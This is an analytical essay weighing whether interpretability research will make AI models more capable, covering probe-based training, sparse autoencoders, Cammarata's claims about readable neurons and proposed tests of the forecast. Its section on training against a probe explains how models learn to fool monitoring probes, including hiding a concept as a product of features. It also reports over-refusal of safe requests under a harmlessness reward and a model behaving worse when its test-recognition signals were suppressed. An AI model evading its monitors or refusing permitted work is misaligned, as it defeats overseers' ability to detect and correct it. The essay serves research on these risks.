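| Rewards from testing each task on the solver | 14.0% | 53,664 |
| Rewards from the probe | 20.0% | 22,592 |

This experiment comes closer than the others to a comparison with equal resources, and the probe did better with less than half the solver attempts. One likely reason is that testing each task gives a noisy reward. A task the solver completes half the time is too easy to be useful, but in about 36% of tests the solver will succeed on only one to three of eight attempts, which makes the task look useful. The probes learn from thousands of results and give graded scores, so they can help even though they classified only 59% to 66% of tasks correctly on balanced test sets.

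The gain also held in a larger model. When the task writer and solver had 27 billion weights each, the share of useful software tasks rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on code repositories not used in training, although this was a single run. On the repositories used to train the task writer, the share rose less, from 21.8% to 26.6%.

But Wolf and colleagues didn't train a solver on the new tasks, so nobody knows whether the tasks would make a solver more capable. The tasks also became repetitive. In the small-solver experiment, 74% were about sorting order, up from 32%. Requiring two probes to approve each task reduced this only to 69%, and the share of useful tasks fell to 17.3%. A solver might soon learn all it could from such similar tasks. The results also don't show that the probe had to read activations, because the researchers didn't compare it with a small classifier that reads the text of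 each task.

Internal signals can also improve results without changing the model. MatterGen designs new materials by turning random noise, step by step, into an arrangement of atoms. The company Radical AI wanted semiconductors within a certain range of band gaps, a property that determines how they conduct electricity. Only 6.5% of MatterGen's proposals were in this range and were stable, new and different from one another. In Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, at each step a probe predicts the band gap of the finished material. The system accepts steps that move the prediction closer to the target range and usually rejects those that move it much further away.

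This produced about 30% more viable candidates, which would raise the success rate from 6.5% to about 8.5%. That is an improvement on a useful scientific task, and it held at every strength of the ordinary method for steering MatterGen toward a property. But rejected steps also use compute, and Goodfire doesn't say how many more candidates MatterGen could have produced with the same compute. The 30% figure is also based on calculated properties, not on materials made in a laboratory.

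Goodfire also reports that probes can detect when a reasoning model has settled on an answer but keeps writing. Stopping the model at that point cut the text it produced by up to 68%, with little loss of accuracy. At best, the model could answer about three times as many questions for the same cost. In a robotics project, Goodfire traced unstable behavior to brittle internal features, but it gives no measurements and doesn't say whether the problem was fixed.

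None of these experiments shows that a general model trained with internal signals becomes more capable than one trained with a strong conventional method using the same total compute. PROPEL could lead to such a result if its tasks teach a solver more than ordinary tasks do.

### Whether training against a probe spoils it

The safety objection to intentional design, that a model may learn to fool the tools used to train it, applies to these experiments too. How likely this is depends on how the probe's score enters training. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of the penalty into two parts, shown here for a penalty charged once for each text:

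average of [ ρ(z) · ∇log π(text) ] + average of [ ρ′(z) · ∇z ]

Here ρ(z) is the penalty for activation z, and π(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text. The term with ∇log π makes texts with a high penalty less likely. The term with ∇z changes the model's activations on the same text, so it can lower the penalty without changing what the model writes. Developers can remove this second term by blocking the gradient through the probe or by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model.

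This made a large difference in the experiments. The scores below measure how well probes detect the unwanted behavior, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each row uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Behavior | Original probe before training | After, with gradient through the probe | After, with that gradient blocked | New probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
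| Opening the answer file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

So the original probe can become almost useless even though a new one could still be trained to detect the same information. This is reassuring only if developers know they need a new probe and have reliable examples to train it on. Longer training did more damage. After 400 updates with the gradient flowing through it, the original probe for harmful answers scored 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

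Repeatedly updating the tool can also lead a network to store a concept in a form the tool can't detect. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found and removed the direction that represented an unwanted concept. When they did this at least once every ten steps, the network learned to store the concept as a product with another feature. Suppose the concept x and the other feature c are each +1 or −1, equally often and independently. The product x · c is then +1 half the time, whatever x is, so a simple probe can't recover x from it. But a later layer that also has c can multiply the product by c to recover x, since c² = 1. The network still used the concept almost as well as before, and only a more complex probe could detect it.

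Even with a frozen copy, a model can still find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. When Fel and colleagues rewarded two models for harmless answers, harmfulness fell almost to zero, but the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralizing passages and repeated refusals. Imperfect rewards commonly cause this problem, and reading the reward from activations doesn't solve it.

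In his essay for Goodfire, McGrath accepts that a naive version of training against a probe will fail, but says that fairly simple changes to the method have held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The hallucination experiment supports this claim, because its reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. McGrath concludes that researchers should test such methods before ruling them out. That seems reasonable for small models, where mistakes do little harm.

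McGrath's other suggestion, separate tools for training and testing, would suit both jobs, because training tools run constantly and have to use little compute, while a final test before release can be slow and thorough. Developers might, for example, use sparse autoencoders during training and have AI agents investigate the finished model. McGrath acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that tools that share an assumption could fail together. If every tool looked for concepts as single directions, a network that used the product code could hide a concept from all of them at once.

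Developers would also need discipline to keep the two sets separate. If a model fails the final test and they adjust the training until a new version passes, the test has influenced the model, even though it was never used to compute gradients. Fel and colleagues recognize that ordinary training already creates similar indirect pressure when developers change rewards in response to cheating they have seen. They leave open whether their mostly favorable results will hold in the largest models and in much longer training runs.

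## Can large models be understood well enough to be designed?

Developers who want to choose what a model learns have to know what its parts do and how changing one will affect the rest. Researchers disagree about how close they are to this, partly because "understanding a model" can mean at least four things. Goodfire's repair of the model that approved of driving after four drinks is a useful example:

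1. Naming parts: a researcher finds a neuron that responds to the number of drinks.
2. Explaining a behavior: the researcher shows that the model answers wrongly because this neuron responds too weakly.
3. Predicting a new behavior: the researcher uses the explanation to work out, before asking, which other questions the model will get wrong.
4. Knowing which change will improve the model: the researcher can pick a change to the weights, the training data or the network design and say in advance that the model will be better for it, including on questions that have nothing to do with drinking.

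Design needs the last of these. Someone could name every neuron in a network and still have no idea how to improve it.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

For about two years, most attempts to name the parts of language models relied on sparse autoencoders. Superposition had seemed to be the main obstacle. In mid-2024, an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, reported very significant progress on superposition and discussed the remaining obstacles. But Olah warned that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

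In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, but the features left a lot out. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from those features instead of the real ones, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that a Stanford team released in early 2025. It tests how well different methods detect concepts in a model and steer what it writes. In response, a later paper argued that sparse autoencoders can beat those baselines. Potts, who advised the AxBench team, recounts the dispute in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a rap that insults both sparse autoencoders and a rival method.

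In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from its work on sparse autoencoders. It had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples didn't cover. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This counts against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability, since the ordinary probe also reads the model's activations. Another problem is that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produce many features that automated scoring rates as interpretable, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a trained model uses the feature.

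In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues described a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped aiming for a nearly complete reverse engineering of models, because progress had been disappointing and explanations were hard to judge without a task to test them on. They now start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model, and measure the result. One of their examples was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed activations linked to recognizing a test.

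This suggests that developers are unlikely to design models from a complete understanding of how they work. It is less clearly evidence against the forecast, because a team that measures its methods on real tasks is more likely to notice when one of them improves a model.

### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

The most serious challenge to this pessimism comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped to cause it. He worked with Olah on the 2020 article *Zoom In*, which made a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars famous as a sign that networks mix unrelated concepts. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that he and most of the field had misread the evidence.

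The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. The corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article, adds flames and a fireboat's water jets, and reports that round objects such as balls and wheels lower the neuron's activation.

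According to Cammarata, researchers had missed this because of how they studied neurons. They had a program adjust the pixels of an image until the image activated a neuron as strongly as possible, then looked at the result. The network had learned from so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron was for. Cammarata's team made the generated images activate the network more like real photographs do, and also studied what suppresses each neuron.

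The new reading makes testable predictions. A Doberman's face, for instance, doesn't activate the neuron. But people can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures, and one this broad may predict the neuron's responses poorly, since photographs are full of V shapes. On October 30, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Comparing the neuron's response to a cat with its response to, say, a gabled roof could show how much the short description leaves out.

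*Zoom In* also described a car detector that fed into a group of apparent dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this as superposition, meaning that the network stored "car" among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera and pass this information to the circuits for both cars and dogs. He knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this way.

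### Recursive generalization against superposition

Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed neurons is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

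The two explanations have different consequences for research. Under superposition, a network groups concepts only because they rarely occur together, so the grouping carries almost no information and researchers have to untangle it first. If neurons grow by generalizing, the grouping is a clue to how the network treats its inputs. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay, in which a neuron in one of the most advanced language models responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they also contained "pr" words.

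His best evidence comes from image models he trained himself. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. He trained a model of the same size on the same data, but with a more modern architecture, and 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained interpretable. The smaller versions had broader neurons. For example, one had a single neuron for cars in general, while a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

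In another experiment, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 were readable, according to 高, though they should have been unreadable if networks use superposition when they run out of neurons. One of them combined the work of ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

This is a weaker test than it looks, because results from image models may not carry over to language models. Superposition is supposed to be useful for concepts that rarely occur together, since they then seldom interfere, but curves occur in almost every photograph. A language model has to store a huge number of facts about particular people and places, each of which almost never matters, so one would expect superposition there.

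*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers evidence for Cammarata's view in language models. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. Judged by its inputs alone, one neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model seems to combine unrelated concepts, because it responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, because the answers are John the Ripper and John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

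They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. So knowledge can be spread across many neurons even when each has a role that people can understand. But when 481 people compared explanations of two older image networks, they recognized a common pattern more reliably in features from methods like sparse autoencoders than in single neurons.

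### What the percentages count

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can act. In Qwen and most other recent language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

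and adds a · w to the model's running representation of the text. Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, g, u and w are lists that the model learned, and SiLU is a function that keeps large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The g part works like a gate. When it is open, the u part decides the sign of the activation a, and the neuron either adds w or subtracts it. A neuron can therefore do one job at its positive pole and a quite different one at its negative pole.

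Counting poles rather than neurons makes the result look better. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ. The remaining 2% to 4% of poles is also a large number, about 65,000 to 130,000 in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the exact figures, which depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several is partly subjective. The tool also mistakenly listed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated because it examined only the preceding text and not the next word, which was "boat".

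A second comparison uses the same model both times. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. Chance could shift that figure by only about four percentage points, but the two results use different standards.

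In 2023, GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Using only that explanation, it then guessed how active the neuron would be at each word of other texts. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the 1.7% consists of 5,203 neurons for which the explanation captured more than half the variance in the real activations. That requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between the guessed and real activations. Suppose GPT-4 correctly described a neuron as responding to Colorado, but its guesses had a correlation of only 0.6 because it couldn't tell how strongly the neuron would respond to each mention. The explanation would capture 36% of the variance and fail, but the neuron could easily pass the new test, which is whether it has one main meaning.

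So Mowshowitz is right that the jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable is not a like-for-like comparison. Earlier results also depended heavily on the standard used. In *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of neurons, or 60% after a change to the architecture. In 2023, Anthropic applied a strict scoring guide to a small one-layer model, and the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14. Scoring the new explanations of GPT-2 XL by the 2023 method would show how much the tools have improved.

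### How AI agents test their descriptions

The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10. The researchers had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, and the researchers then tested how much someone could predict from the description alone.

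Given only the description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages the neuron would respond to from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron responds. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out almost 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

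A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values that an AI model guessed from the description. Removing a neuron makes its model's predictions worse, and the guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a vague description would be little help in writing such texts.

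Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. They argue that weak activations, where descriptions are least reliable, don't matter much, because switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts (the parts it uses selectively) raised the loss by only 2.9%. Even that increase matters for a large model. With a scaling exponent of 0.1 and no floor on the loss, it is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the training compute.

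inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this pattern holds in 23 open models, by measuring how many neurons each needs to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A larger model is therefore tidier in proportion and still involves far more parts in every prediction. When inneratom-ai included a part of Goodfire's model that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, the share of active neurons kept under their rule rose from about 8% to about 18%.

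The main reason to think researchers could study millions of neurons is that agents could do the work, which people could never do by hand. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each explanation limits what the neighboring neurons could be doing, as in a crossword. He also thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. His most optimistic suggestion is that interpretability might be mostly solved in the near term, which he presents as highly speculative.

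### The objections to the essay

According to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, much of the enthusiasm came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were less enthusiastic. One OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

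Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He thinks the essay is too quick to say that a neuron has a single meaning, and several of its examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but combinations are a real problem because a model with 1.6 million neurons has more than a trillion pairs of them, and most computations probably involve many more than two neurons.

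*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher assessments. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and complained that the essay makes the field look more advanced to the public than it is. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

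Potts spoke before the technical paper appeared, and "hunch" now seems too strong a word for the claim that most neurons have functions we can describe. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone could have a fair description of 90% of the words in a language and still understand very little of what people write in it.

Incomplete understanding is a bigger problem for safety than for capability. A guarantee that a model won't deceive anyone fails if researchers miss a single dangerous combination. But a developer who wants a more capable model can accept an incomplete explanation, try the change it suggests and check whether scores improve.

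### Models designed to be readable

Guide Labs, a startup in San Francisco, designs its models to be interpretable from the start. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a language model with 8 billion weights. It makes each prediction from about 33,000 concepts labeled in advance, about 100,000 concepts it discovers during training, and a remainder that neither group covers. The company reports that models trained this way become more interpretable as they get larger.

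Guide Labs reported this result about its own models, which are far smaller than the best ones. If it holds, readable models need not fall further behind as they grow. But Guide Labs says Steerling has about 90% of the capability of existing models, though it was trained on less data, so readability hasn't yet made a model better than its competitors. Researchers also need to monitor the remainder, because a larger model could rely on it more for difficult tasks.

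### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have made the most progress on naming the parts of models. Even if the 90% figure is considerably too high, agents can now write useful descriptions of a large share of neurons in models with tens of billions of weights, which seemed out of reach in 2023.

Researchers can explain some behaviors of large models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method for tracing circuits gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model did. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviors in modified models. They also concluded that most of the methods they tested for "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge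 instead.

The conclusion that a model has hidden knowledge comes close to predicting a new behavior, since that knowledge could come back under the right conditions. Most other successful predictions concern single neurons. It is much harder to predict from a model's internals how it will handle a new kind of task.

There is very little evidence that researchers know in advance which change will improve a model. Shone and Dunlap could steer models with neurons about as well as with trained methods, but not better, and the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. In Goodfire's experiments on sycophancy, one penalty worked and several others based on the same internal signals failed. Researchers who could predict the effect of each penalty could have picked the right one before testing them.

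Cammarata's own account of image models also reverses the forecast's order of cause and effect. He attributes the mess in InceptionV1's last layers to architectural flaws that made those layers learn badly. Other researchers fixed the flaws to get better results, and the networks became readable as a side effect. Still, this suggests a use for interpretability, since a layer that nobody can read may be learning badly. Developers could look for such layers in today's models and try to repair them, but nobody has yet shown that this leads to a more capable language model.

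### Whether a model can be predicted without running it

Some people doubt that researchers will ever get much further, because running a sufficiently complex system may be the only way to find out what it will do. Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist and physicist, calls this computational irreducibility. His favorite example is a row of black and white cells in which the color of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern it produces looks random, and Wolfram argues that there is no general shortcut for working out a distant row. In 2024 he applied the idea to neural networks. He thinks training picks out whatever complicated process happens to perform the task, so there may be no simple explanation of how it works. Ball has also doubted that neural networks will ever be explainable in a way that satisfies human reason.

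This argument gives strong reason to doubt that we can predict everything a model will do, but weaker reason to doubt that we can predict something useful. Engineers can calculate the pressure in a tank of gas without following every molecule, and scaling laws predict a model's average error without any knowledge of what the model has learned. Trained networks are also not arbitrary programs. If a model needs only a minority of its neurons for each token, and a sentence of English can roughly describe when one of them will respond, then at least some of the model's workings can be compressed.

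Designing a model also requires a different kind of prediction. Developers can run a finished model on a new question at almost no cost, so they lose little if they can't predict its answer. They would like to predict the result of a training run that takes months. Even an incomplete explanation is useful for this if it is right more often than the guesses they would otherwise make.

Suppose one proposed change in 20 improves a model. A developer who tests proposals at random will need 20 trial runs on average to find an improvement. If partial understanding raises the odds to one in five, the average falls to five runs, and the developer saves three quarters of the compute used for such tests. That would be very valuable, but the developer would eventually have found the same improvement by trial and error. To have a larger effect, understanding would have to lead researchers to changes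 that nobody would otherwise have tried.

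## What would confirm or refute the forecast

If partial understanding helps developers find improvements they would otherwise have missed, their models should get better without extra compute. Researchers can measure that gain and compare it with the gains from all other sources over the same period.

### From a lower loss to a gain in compute

The unit for this comparison, the compute-equivalent gain, follows from the simple scaling law, in which the part of the loss above the floor L₀ equals A · C^(−α). Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a loss of L₁, and a new method lowers this to L₂ with the same compute. The old method would need a larger amount of compute, C′, to reach L₂. This gives two equations:

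L₁ − L₀ = A · C^(−α)

L₂ − L₀ = A · C′^(−α)

Dividing the first by the second removes A and leaves (C′/C)^α on the right, so

gain = C′/C = ((L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀))^(1/α)

As an invented example, suppose α = 0.05, the floor L₀ is 1.5, and an interpretability finding lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.99. The part above the floor falls from 0.50 to 0.49, or 2%. The gain is (0.50/0.49)²⁰, or about 1.5. A change that looks trivial on a graph is therefore equivalent to using 50% more compute, because compute reduces the loss so slowly.

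Now suppose that all sources of progress together had the same effect that year as 12 times the compute. The other sources must then have contributed a factor of 8, since 1.5 × 8 = 12. Logarithms turn these factors into shares that add up to 100%, and the finding's share is

ln 1.5 / ln 12 ≈ 0.41 / 2.48 ≈ 16%

This percentage is sensitive to uncertain numbers. If α is 0.1, the same 2% cut is equivalent to only 1.22 times the compute, and the share falls to 8%. If α stays at 0.05 but the floor is 1.7, the drop from 2.00 to 1.99 is equivalent to almost twice the compute, and the share rises to 27%. The yearly total is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth from pre-training at over tenfold a year and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds another threefold. With a total of 30 instead of 12, the share in the original example would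 be 12%. Anyone who reports a gain should therefore publish the fitted curve and repeat the runs to rule out luck.

By the same formula, interpretability would be a main driver only if it cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 7.7% every year, which is the cut that fivefold yearly growth in compute produces when α = 0.05.

How much credit interpretability gets also depends on the baseline, because improvements overlap. Suppose interpretability alone doubles effective compute and better data alone triples it, but both together multiply it by four instead of six. Measured on a log scale, interpretability gets half the credit if researchers add it first and only 21% if they add it last. Gundlach and colleagues show that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress can be exponential relative to one older design and zero relative to another. The fairest baseline for the forecast is a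 developer's best current recipe, since any new method would have to improve on that.

### What loss leaves out

Post-training can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Leo Gao of OpenAI suggests in *leogao's shortform* that the reasoning model o3 may even have been a step backwards in pre-training loss. So researchers have to measure performance on tasks, and the result depends heavily on which tasks they choose. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

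Their procedure is to test a model with and without the new method, estimate how much training compute the unimproved model would need to match the score it gets with the method, and divide that by the compute actually used. Often no unimproved model of the right size exists, so researchers can give only a minimum for this ratio, by finding a larger unimproved model that the improved one beats.

To apply this to interpretability, someone outside the company should choose a broad set of tasks before training begins and keep some of them secret. Gao warns that developers optimize for known benchmarks until the scores mean little. Using a geometric mean of the gains, as Chen and colleagues did for alignment failures, would keep one very large gain from dominating the average.

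The compute used per answer also has to stay equal. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best one. This was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Probes that keep monitoring a model after training, as in Goodfire's work on hallucinations, also add compute to each answer. Even with these precautions, the results will be rough, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the rate of improvement from such methods as challenging to measure.

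### A test for each version of the claim

With a common unit, each version of the forecast can have a test and a deadline. The thresholds below are judgment calls. They assume that a year of progress improves models about as much as 12 times the compute would.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability helps at the margin | A leading model gets worse when its developer removes a change that came from studying activations or weights | No such change survives a test at full scale by the end of 2027 |
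| It is one important source of gains | A gain of at least 1.3-fold a year from 2027 to 2029, or 10% of progress | A clearly smaller gain over those years |
| It is the main driver | A larger gain than compute or any other line of research over those years | Any other source contributes more |
| No further breakthrough is possible without it | Nothing within a fixed period | One breakthrough without it, of a size agreed beforehand |

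The claim that interpretability is necessary is easier to refute than to confirm. Ten years of breakthroughs that all relied on interpretability would support it without confirming it, because other methods might also have worked. A general slowdown in AI wouldn't confirm it either, because a shortage of chips, money or data could also cause one. A reasonable definition of a breakthrough would be a new method that improves performance across a broad set of tasks by as much as using at least ten times the compute would. One estimate puts the gain from the move to reasoning models at about ten times.

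### An experiment with two teams

In the best test, a developer would give two teams the same compute, data and starting code, and assign researchers and AI agents to them at random. One team would be allowed to study the model's internals and use what it found, while the other could look only at outputs, losses and test scores. After six months or a year, both would train models with their best recipes, and outsiders would compare the results.

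The compute budget has to include training probes and sparse autoencoders, so that the second team can use the same amount of compute for ordinary experiments. The developer also has to decide what counts as looking inside the model. Engineers routinely monitor the size of activations and gradients to keep training stable, and a team that couldn't do this would be at an unfair disadvantage. A third team, allowed informal checks of activations but no sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis, would help separate the effects of interpretability in the broad sense from those in the narrow sense.

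Both teams would need to train models of several sizes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help little, or even hurt, until compute increases. Suppose one method gives gains of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 at three levels of compute, each ten times the last, while another gives 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. A test at the smallest size would favor the first method, but the second would be far more valuable to a leading developer.

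Luck can hide a small gain from interpretability, but not a large one. Suppose chance typically moves each team's result up or down by a factor of 1.5. If the true gain is also a factor of 1.5, the experiment would need about eight pairs of teams to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence. A fivefold gain would probably stand out with a single pair. So if interpretability were already a main driver, one well-run comparison would probably reveal it.

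A company is unlikely to deny half its best researchers useful tools for a year, but AI agents make a smaller version of that experiment feasible. Chen and colleagues already compared searches with and without activation steering in their study of sycophancy. Someone could repeat that design with general capability as the goal, running each condition several times and doing a final test on larger models. The result would apply most directly to research done by agents, which may soon make up most AI research.

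### Weaker evidence, from most to least useful

Without such an experiment, observers will have to rely on indirect signs. A sign is informative only if it is much more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false. For someone who gives the forecast a 10% chance, evidence that is five times as likely if the forecast is true should raise this to about 36%, while evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely should raise it to 12%.

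Gains that grow with model size deserve the most weight, perhaps close to that factor of five. They would suggest that a method will matter in the largest models, where most small-scale improvements shrink or disappear. The main danger is a poorly tuned baseline. If researchers tune the new method at every size but reuse the old method's settings, the gap will widen for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Testing at least three model sizes, spread over a hundredfold range of compute, would make a misleading trend less likely.

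Gains that outsiders reproduce come next. Independent teams have less reason to favor the method and can catch mistakes, but they usually work with small open models and may repeat any flaws in the original comparison. The *Martian Interpretability Challenge* argues that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, or on hand-picked examples. A successful replication should therefore compare the method with the best one that doesn't use a model's internals.

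A technical report on a leading model that credits an interpretability finding would be weaker evidence, unless it also gave results with and without the change. A team might filter its training data mostly by having a language model read the text, add one probe, and call the whole process interpretability because the label is fashionable. Citations also call for caution. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists a 2026 work by Alibaba's Qwen team as an example of intentional design. That suggests a major developer is interested, but Goodfire sells the approach and gives no figure for the gain in that example. If technical reports don't mention interpretability, that is weak evidence too, since companies keep many kinds of improvement secret.

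The share of compute and staff that companies devote to interpretability shows what they expect from it more reliably than a press release does, because it costs them money. But they also have reasons to fund it other than advancing AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations. He also wants a "brain scan" that reveals a model's dangerous tendencies as well as its cognitive strengths and weaknesses, and only the strengths and weaknesses bear directly on capability. Staff numbers may also become misleading as AI agents take over the work, because a shrinking team could be producing more research.

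Leading developers' purchases of interpretability services should count least as evidence. OpenAI hired Goodfire to watch for unexpected behavior, and OpenAI could renew that contract for years without getting a more capable model. A contract would be more informative if payment depended on making models more capable with the same compute.

### What would count against the forecast, and when

Some disappointing results would be informative within a few years:

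- **End of 2027.** Nobody has shown publicly that training with internal signals produces a more generally capable model than strong conventional training with the same total compute. By then, almost two years will have passed since Goodfire published its essay on intentional design. This would count moderately against that approach, and less against uses of interpretability in network design.
- **March 2028.** OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by this date. If agents are doing most of the research and do just as well without access to a model's internals, the main-driver claim will look very weak.
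- **End of 2028.** Developers of the best open models still can't point to an interpretability finding that was worth more than a few percent of compute. Open models matter here because outsiders can remove a component, retrain a smaller version and see what changes.
- **End of 2029.** Interpretability's combined gain over three years is below about twofold. That would refute the claim that it is an important source of gains, as defined above, and with it the main-driver claim for that period.
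- **End of 2035.** Benzon's window for understanding closes. If understanding still hasn't come, his timeline is wrong. If a breakthrough of the agreed size has come without it, so is his main claim.

If repeated tests showed that the gains from interpretability shrink as models grow, that would count against the forecast, whenever it happened. The failure of a single method would not, because researchers have tried only a few ways to use internal signals in training.

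### Predictions and markets about understanding models

Several people have made dated predictions about interpretability, though mostly about understanding models rather than improving them. Gao created a market on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, on whether researchers will fully interpret a model at the level of GPT-2 by 2028. He wanted to see whether people think this line of research is promising. Gao said that work done largely by AI assistants would count, but a solution found after an AI takeover would not. One reader objected that the research could produce useful ideas even if nobody fully understands a model by the deadline.

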